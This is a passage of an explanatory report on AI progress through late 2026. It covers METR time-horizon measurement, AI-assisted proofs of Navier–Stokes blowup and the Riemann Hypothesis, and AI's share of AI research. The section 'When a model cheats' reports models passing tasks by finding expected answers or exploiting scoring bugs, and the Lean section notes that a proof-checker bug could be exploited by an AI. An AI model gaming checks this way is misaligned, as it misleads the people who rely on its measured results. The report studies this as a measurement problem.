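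The rest comes from the tasks. With the January collection, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. GPT-5's horizon is 26 times GPT-4's on the original tasks and 61 times on the new ones. The two models were released 29 months apart, so the doubling time between them is about six months on the original tasks and five on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also notes that the 131-day figure is within the margin of error of the older one. The 196-day figure didn't change because METR reused its old estimates for the models released before 2023.

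Measuring tasks in minutes and hours creates another problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for a machine rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

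Some of the apparent speed in 2023 and 2024 may therefore be an artefact of the units, because the best models were crossing that range in those years. But the units can't explain the speed in 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat stretch. Nine months later, Opus 4.5 had a horizon more than five times as long, which is a doubling every 3.7 months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also provides a rough check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The check isn't fully independent, because the index also relies on tasks that can be scored, but the fast pace at least isn't limited to METR's collection of tasks.

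### Few long tasks, and few people to time on them

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model passes some tasks and fails others. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that this became difficult as models improved, because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This helped, but the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate itself.

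For Opus 4.6, METR's range was 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that this range was too wide to show whether the apparent acceleration was real. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, the bottom of the range implies a doubling every five months, and the top implies a doubling every two months. METR's David Rein didn't dispute the uncertainty and urged people to take the words "extremely noisy" seriously.

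The human times are uncertain too. METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the people METR timed were a very small, biased sample drawn from its researchers' peers.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors of this kind could matter. METR normally treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those averages widened the margins of error on horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because tasks that some people failed are harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could lengthen or shorten horizons by a factor of 2.3.

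The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the proportional growth from one model to the next stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR might have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. METR would then be underestimating the length of its longest tasks, and therefore the recent growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

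METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer. Naam reports that a specialist who already knows the field might be as much as ten times faster, so a task that takes the programmer a week could take the specialist half a day. This doesn't make the horizon wrong, but an employer who wants to replace a specialist should expect much less from a machine with a one-week horizon than "a week" suggests.

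### When a model cheats

A model can also get a passing score without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer or exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. In METR's June 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

Counting a cheated attempt as a failure lowers the curve, counting it as a success raises it, and leaving it out gives a result in between. At the long end, the curve is shallow and rests on few tasks, so changing a handful of results can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50%. Depending on how cheating is counted, the estimate ranges from 11 hours to 270, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

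Counting cheating as failure seems the best choice for measuring what work a model will deliver. But it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Neither method accounts for cheating that goes unnoticed.

### The November 2026 update

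By February, AI agents had completed some very well-specified software projects, such as a web browser and a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, argues that the measured horizons were too low, because this work, though imperfect, was better than they would have suggested. It also says METR probably couldn't produce enough new tasks to keep up through the end of the year.

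METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update evaluates publicly available models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and its full title adds that those abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the update includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones.

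The exponential trend continued on the time-horizon tasks. At the earlier rate of doubling every 3.6 months, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, close to Astra's time horizon of a working week. The longer tasks should make Astra's figure more credible than one extrapolated from a collection that stops at 16 hours. The human times are still uncertain, because at least some of the new task lengths are estimates too.

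Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks involve judging whether something is good when no program can check the answer, as researchers do when they choose what to work on next.

Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Faisal says no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. They may be using different standards, since a design could be competent without being one METR wants to use. It would also help to know how often a skilled newcomer's designs pass, because most ideas from people fail too.

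Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who would rather measure power than intelligence, welcomed the more creative evaluations and said the results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will stay hard to establish. The tasks have no natural unit of measurement, and an expert has to mark each attempt.

METR has also tried measuring open-ended work in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so the easy improvements were gone.

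METR estimated that each further 1% of speed takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. That figure is very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates. The AI agents could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but found many of them unoriginal.

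So the newer agents were worth using for small improvements, but a larger budget was better spent on people. A pass on a fixed-length task can hide this, because it doesn't show whether the agent would have kept finding improvements with more time.

### What a horizon of a week would mean

A horizon of a week doesn't mean a model can do any job for a week. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a computer can score every task, none involves working with or competing against other agents, few limit resources, and a single mistake has serious consequences in few of them. Lee notes that workplace tasks connect to other tasks, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

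METR has acknowledged from the start that software and research are only part of what people do. In 2025, it tried to estimate horizons for other activities, including self-driving and using a computer, and warned that much of the data was less robust. The models' abilities are so uneven that there is no reason to expect one horizon to fit every activity. Even within AI research, the results depend on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for its agents on the company's own tasks of two to four hours, and Naam argues from such figures that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice.

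Still, a week would be a remarkable result. A machine working alone would succeed about half the time on well-defined software tasks that take a skilled person a full working week. In early 2023, machines succeeded that often only on tasks that take a few minutes. A company could run many copies at once and keep the successes wherever it can check them easily, so the effect on this sort of work could be large well before anyone would trust a single attempt.

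A 50% horizon of a week would not show that a machine had surpassed people at week-long tasks. METR's human times come from people who succeeded, so they don't show whether people would fail those tasks more or less often than the machine. Where nobody succeeded, METR uses a rough estimate of the time. That may be good enough for a software task, but it is hard to see how anyone could have estimated a time for the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

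A week is also short by the standards of an organisation. Marcus points out that a software engineer's real job may be overseeing projects that last months or years. Much of that time goes into deciding what to build, noticing that the original plan was wrong and getting other people to change their plans. A series of successful week-long tasks could produce the same result, but only if a person or machine keeps choosing the right next task.

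## Unsolved problems in mathematics and science

A model could have memorised the answers to benchmark questions, but not the solution to an unsolved problem. Generations of specialists have also failed to solve the famous ones, even with journals, seminars and one another's partial results to help them. Solving a famous problem is therefore one of the few achievements by which a machine can be compared with a whole profession rather than with individuals.

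This evidence has weaknesses. AI companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom list the ones their models fail to solve. Some open problems have attracted so little attention that the first serious attempt might succeed. Models also build on published mathematics, so it can be hard to tell how much of a solution they contributed themselves.

A formal proof can be very long without solving anything new. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But it showed that machines could write formal proofs on a scale no human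 team had attempted.

### From a geometry puzzle to moving fluids

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. Four points can form at most five such pairs, when arranged as two equilateral triangles that share a side, but the question becomes very hard for large numbers of points. According to Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

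In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and failed. It found a new result on a related question, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers, but judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. The attempt is useful because it is one of the few failures on record.

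September's result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time, which is called a blowup. Real water can't do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped fully describing the flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each.

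According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI said on 8 September that about 10,000 agents running an internal model had proved that a fluid starting at rest can blow up if an outside force pushes it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules allow such a force. The institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", and OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million.

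Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had released AI-assisted proofs of blowup for related equations. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the underlying approach, which builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections. The slowly varying part of the flow amplifies each correction until it dominates the flow, and then the next round begins. Alpöge and Buckmaster extended this human approach with a lot of help from AI.

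Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on the pair's work, including drafts they had kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen any of the work before it was released, and that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

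The dispute affects more than credit, because the result is stronger evidence of independent ability if OpenAI's agents found the forced version by themselves than if somebody pointed them towards it. A mathematician who knows which version of a problem is close to being solved has a big advantage over one who knows only the problem. The only investigation reported so far is OpenAI's own, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents had that help.

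On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a blowup with no outside force. This would be a stronger theorem than OpenAI's, but the evidence for it was weaker when Hindustan Times described it. The pair had not yet released a numerical data file needed to check a key step, and nobody outside the team had checked the result.

### Hundreds of results in a day

On 6 October, OpenAI released so many results at once that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while Head Topics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) counts 722 research papers. A few results with more than one paper each could explain the difference.

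Head Topics adds that OpenAI has already retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, so the total is not a count of established theorems. It also measures difficulty poorly, since one deep result can be worth more than a hundred routine ones. But even if a tenth of the papers are wrong, about 650 remain, far more than specialists can read carefully in a few weeks. The mathematician Kit Yates expects this kind of shortage of expert readers to become normal. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck.

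One of OpenAI's October results soon helped a competitor. According to thezvi's newsletter article *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's timeline of his work on the hypothesis begins with that result.

### What the Riemann Hypothesis claims

A prime number is a whole number greater than one that is divisible only by one and itself. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1896 how common they are on average. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how far the actual count can differ from that average.

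Bernhard Riemann connected this question to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

This sum is linked to the primes because it equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p<sup>−s</sup>), for each prime p. The sum only works for some values of s, but Riemann extended the function to almost all complex numbers, which have two parts and can be drawn as points on a plane. Some of the points where the function equals zero are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others lie on a single vertical line, where the first part of s is ½.

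If that is true, the primes stray from the estimate as little as they possibly can. For x above a few thousand, the hypothesis implies

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

where π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is the standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. The actual error there is about 38,000.

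Computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but there are infinitely many zeros, and a single one off the line would make the hypothesis false. Hundreds of published theorems assume the hypothesis, so the proof made them all unconditional.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge was unusually well prepared for this problem. He holds a doctorate from Princeton and won the prize for America's best young mathematics researcher. After finishing at Harvard in 2014, he told an interviewer that his dream was to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He worked with an internal version of Claude, and his timeline covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

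He writes in his four-page note that he chose the direction. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov built an auxiliary polynomial that has a zero, repeated many times, at every solution of an equation. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions.

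Checking for repeated zeros requires calculus, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each link in the chain plays the role of one more repeat. He credits Claude with suggesting that the chain have √X links for a problem about numbers up to X, so a thousand links for numbers up to a million. He wrote that this suggestion alone would amaze other mathematicians, and that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

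Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report, summarises one of the argument's central ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. In a simple version, a whole number divisible by 2<sup>100</sup> must be either zero or at least 2<sup>100</sup> in size, so if you can show that it is smaller, it must be zero.

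Almost all the evidence for who did what comes from Alpöge himself. His account is more believable because he gave Claude credit he could have kept, but Claude is his employer's product, and he gave it the credit the day after the company floated on the stock market. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical reading of it was false. He also warned that his description of Claude's parts came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", because he isn't yet an expert in that mathematics.

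Some mathematicians see the proof as "centaur science", in which a person and a machine discover something neither could have found alone. Alpöge's account fits that description, but it doesn't show what Claude could have done with a less capable partner. Comparing the November success with the failed attempt in August doesn't settle this either, because the success might be due to Alpöge's guidance, a better model, or the idea OpenAI published in between.

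### Seventeen million lines and four checks

Alpöge released no written proof. He posted 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and said he would write up the argument properly once he understood it. His note also mentioned a written draft of over 250,000 pages, which many reports repeated. On 23 November he said the draft had been a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

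A Lean file can be free of errors and still not prove what its author claims. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked the proof against four criteria, which a blog about formal mathematics had set out eight days before the release. On 21 November they certified that the proof met all four.

| What might be wrong | How people checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't really the Riemann Hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
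| The code doesn't run | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same proof file |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
| A step is invalid, or the checking software has a fault | Lean's official checker and several independent ones went through the proof |

A fault in the software was a serious possibility. In early September the security company Trail of Bits had shown that a bug in Lean let a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and that Lean's developers have since fixed it. An AI trained to get Lean to accept proofs might find such a loophole without anyone intending it to.

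Independent checkers make this much less likely, because the same loophole would have to exist in programs that different people wrote in different languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The teams ran their checks on a plain copy of the proof's logical steps, so any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

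Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes. ENTER.CO reports that he also checked which axioms the proof relies on and found only Lean's three standard ones. This means nobody had added the Riemann Hypothesis as an assumption.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues used Claude to cut the proof from seventeen million lines of code to about 76,000. They also produced a version of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read. Rubinstein and Sutherland both reported that the shorter proof passed their checks. The original length was therefore a bad measure of the argument's depth, and it did not show that people could never follow the proof.

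### What the checks leave open

The classical Riemann Hypothesis now has a proof at least as secure as most theorems in mathematics. Some coverage was slow to reflect this. Forshaw (2026) still called it a claim in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* on 4 December, nearly two weeks after the proof was certified.

A proof can be valid without anybody understanding why the theorem is true. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, was excited to see the problem solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times Australia.

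People are now trying to turn the code into ordinary mathematics. By the end of November there were two written accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, and Rubinstein had an incomplete draft of 265 pages. AI did a large share of this writing, and nobody had independently reviewed the two long accounts in full.

Passing the Lean checks doesn't guarantee that these written accounts are right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with a school-level example. They gave a chatbot a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof used the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0. The chatbot replaced it with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the formal proof even though the written proof was wrong.

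Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, because the two use different arguments. They argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct, so human referees still need to check it. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

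The checks also can't show how original the ideas are. In March, Tao had said that people prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Rubinstein's account suggests that the proof makes such a connection, linking the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised people. Early reviewers say that the proof relies on a wide range of existing results, and that a core idea is to adapt older methods to the whole numbers. The proof looks like a very inventive combination of known tools, but mathematicians will need time to judge whether it is more than that.

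The code also doesn't show which ideas Alpöge suggested and which Claude found alone. A full log of their sessions could help separate their contributions, though it would still be hard to divide the credit for an idea that developed over many exchanges.

### The wider hypothesis, the rival proof and the prize

Alpöge says the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which applies to a family of relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. These give each term of the sum a weight that depends on its remainder after division by some fixed number. Dividing by four, for example, gives

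1 − 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/5<sup>s</sup> − 1/7<sup>s</sup> + …

This function helps compare the primes that leave a remainder of 1 with those that leave 3. The generalised hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of all these functions also have a real part of ½, which would mean that primes are spread very evenly among the possible remainders.

The certificate of 21 November covers only the classical hypothesis, and Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that this was still the case five days later. But Sutherland's checks covered five theorems, including generalised versions, and the shortened proof keeps all five. The generalised hypothesis therefore has strong evidence but not the same formal endorsement. A further extension that the company Axiom Math announced on 29 November is less certain, because it assumes three outside results and somebody still has to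 confirm that the code states them correctly.

Hours after Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a different one without any help from AI. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier. His manuscript is about 940 pages long, and he says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, a person working without AI will have come close to solving the problem at about the same time as AI did. So far, the only checked proof is the one AI helped to find.

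The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay the prize. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that these rules predate AI. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement historic but says that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute meant the prize to encourage both correct answers and the new ideas people gain from struggling to find them, and a formal proof doesn't automatically give people those ideas.

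### Whether mathematical ability carries over

Yates thinks people will remember November as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans at arguably the most difficult kind of thinking. That view is defensible for mathematics, although the winning side included one of the mathematicians best prepared for this problem. The implications for other fields are much less clear.

Alexandr Wang drew the broadest conclusion, that raw intelligence is no longer the obstacle in other fields either. Bridson holds a similar but more cautious view. He compared mathematics to a canary in a coal mine, an early sign of changes that will reach the rest of science and society, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, an Israeli report on his BBC interview.

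Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, also used the image of the canary, but as a sign of danger. He argued that sceptics could dismiss earlier results because AI might have solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it, whereas people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the test to watch. This is a good answer to one kind of cherry-picking, since nobody chose the target after seeing which problems AI had solved. But the Riemann Hypothesis could still be a problem that happened to suit AI, because fame doesn't make a problem representative of other intellectual work.

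He compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but engineers know that the same equipment can enrich the uranium to that level, and most of the work is already done by the time it reaches 15%. People disagree, however, about whether the same process leads AI from proofs to everything else.

The main reply is that mathematics is a special case, because the proof checker Lean can give models exact feedback in training with little effort. When searching for a proof, a system can also try an idea, find the error and try again within minutes. Most fields lack this kind of feedback. A biologist may wait months to learn whether an experiment worked, and a government may never find out whether a different policy would have been better.

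Yudkowsky's prediction allows for much of this. He expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which he says unfortunately includes improving AI. So he and the people who stress checking could agree about government policy and still disagree about how much AI research a computer can test, since a program can measure whether a change raises a model's score but not whether the score is worth improving.

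Easy checking doesn't fully explain the proof. Lean could check whether Claude's steps were valid, but not whether a half-formed idea was promising. Suggesting a chain of √X theta lifts took judgement about where to look, which is useful in any science. But models might need a great deal of checkable practice to learn that judgement. Results elsewhere are mixed. AI beat expert debaters at changing people's minds, a task with no answer key, but METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

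Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the material it gave Claude already contained an important part of the discovery.

This resembles the Navier–Stokes dispute, in which people also argued about who had seen whose work. But mathematicians could determine whether the result was true without settling who deserved credit, because a Lean proof is valid whoever wrote it. No program can check a claim about an enzyme in that way, so biologists have to test it in a laboratory. Only a record of what Claude had been told can show how much Claude added.

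The enzyme case therefore supports Wang's conclusion only weakly, but it isn't evidence that models lack scientific ability. In a fairer test, a model and a group of experts would receive the same unpublished data, propose experiments, and record their predictions before anyone ran the experiments. If the model's proposals repeatedly did better than the experts' in fields where results take months, the special nature of mathematics would no longer explain the model's success.

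## How much of AI research AI now does

The argument for an intelligence explosion begins with AI doing AI research. The most direct evidence on whether a turning point is near is therefore how much of that research AI does now and how much this has sped up progress.

Evidence of how much AI research AI now does has to come from inside the companies, which report several different kinds. Test scores can't measure it, because a company with a very capable model may still have to wait for experiments.

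### Code, tasks, researchers and progress

People often quote four quantities as if they were the same.

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest part of its contribution to measure. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff accepted into the company's shared codebase in May. That figure counts every line, however unimportant.

How often an AI agent finishes the tasks people give it depends heavily on what those tasks are.

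Researcher speed-up compares how much people get done with and without AI. According to The Decoder, the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview was the median answer in an internal survey of 130 employees. Such figures are mostly people's guesses about their own work, because nobody can observe the same person doing the same week's work both with and without AI.

The speed-up of AI progress is how much faster models improve now than they did before, or than they would without AI. This is the quantity that matters for an intelligence explosion, and it can be small even when the other three are large.

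### Why 80% of the code need not mean five times the speed

If people write only a fifth of the code, they work less than five times as fast, because researchers do more than write code and it takes time to request, check and repair the code AI writes.

Take a researcher who works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them on code. The other 20 go on planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI writes 80% of the code at no cost in time, the coding shrinks from 20 hours to 4. The same week's work now takes 24 hours, so she is 40/24, or about 1.7, times as fast. In general, if code takes up a fraction c of the working time and AI removes a fraction a of that, the speed-up is

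1 / (1 − ac)

The last column of the table assumes that checking AI's code takes a quarter of the time it would have taken to write.

| Share of time spent on code before AI | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, someone who used to spend half her time coding could at most double her speed. And if she still writes her usual 100 lines while an agent adds 400 lines of optional charts and tests, AI has written 80% of the code without saving her any time.

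Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR applied this kind of reasoning in reverse to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. A commenter on Kwa's note explained that if coding was half the job and the other half was a strict bottleneck, sensible staff would never more than double their code, because nobody would have time to use the rest. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work isn't such a strict bottleneck or that much of the extra code is worth less.

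Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that researchers would then be more than twice as productive under every standard economic model. He notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption is the weak point, because Anthropic itself thought Claude's code was somewhat worse than people's in late 2025. The Decoder also quotes the company calling the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

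The time it takes to run experiments is a similar bottleneck, so progress speeds up less than researchers do. If researchers' work and running experiments each account for half the time an improvement takes, and only the researchers get faster, making them four times as fast speeds up progress 1.6 times. Making them twelve times as fast speeds it up 1.8 times. Real teams can do better by designing smaller experiments or thinking harder before they run one, but nobody knows by how much.

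### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic said it used its own models to make the ratings.

If the 26% is time that people would otherwise have spent, and supervision takes no time, the formula above gives a speed-up of about 1.35 times from that work alone. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the total could be higher. But Claude's share of the progress can't be inferred from its share of the work, because the most valuable idea of the year might have taken one person an afternoon.

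In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. Even so, several teams at OpenAI stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work.

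In November, OpenAI reported how often agents finished tasks entirely on their own. On tasks of two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46%, the figure Naam cites against METR's chart. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied a lot by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian news report.

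| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Agents did worst on code for running a model, even though a computer can test whether that code works and how fast it is, so easy checking can't explain this pattern by itself. Agents may have struggled because such code has to fit into a large existing system, but researchers might also be handing over only the hardest parts.

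OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March could come from changes in what researchers delegate. If agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring grows from a fifth of all tasks to three fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% without any agent improving. Changes in delegation can also make the measured improvement too small, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks. Help Net Security reports that researchers were assigning more complex work.

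The agents' running time also rose from half a workday per researcher per day in May to 5.7 workdays in October, counting eight hours of continuous running as a workday. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day. More running time doesn't show that more research got done. In September, when the whole research organisation was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI had not shown a matching rise in scientific output. Researchers were running a record number of experiments each, but they also had more computing power.

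OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That assumes a team's output is proportional to its size. If output grows only with the square root of team size, because people duplicate one another's work, losing 40% of the team reduces output by 23%, and agents make the team about 1.3 times as productive. These answers are opinions, but people may think more carefully about what they would give up than about how productive they feel.

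In OpenAI's report, pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, attributed every key idea behind GPT-6 Astra to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later stages of training and on safety credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

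In one area of research, AI has gone from contributing no ideas to contributing some, judging by the memories of a few people. They may forget where an idea came from or hesitate to credit a tool. One researcher thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

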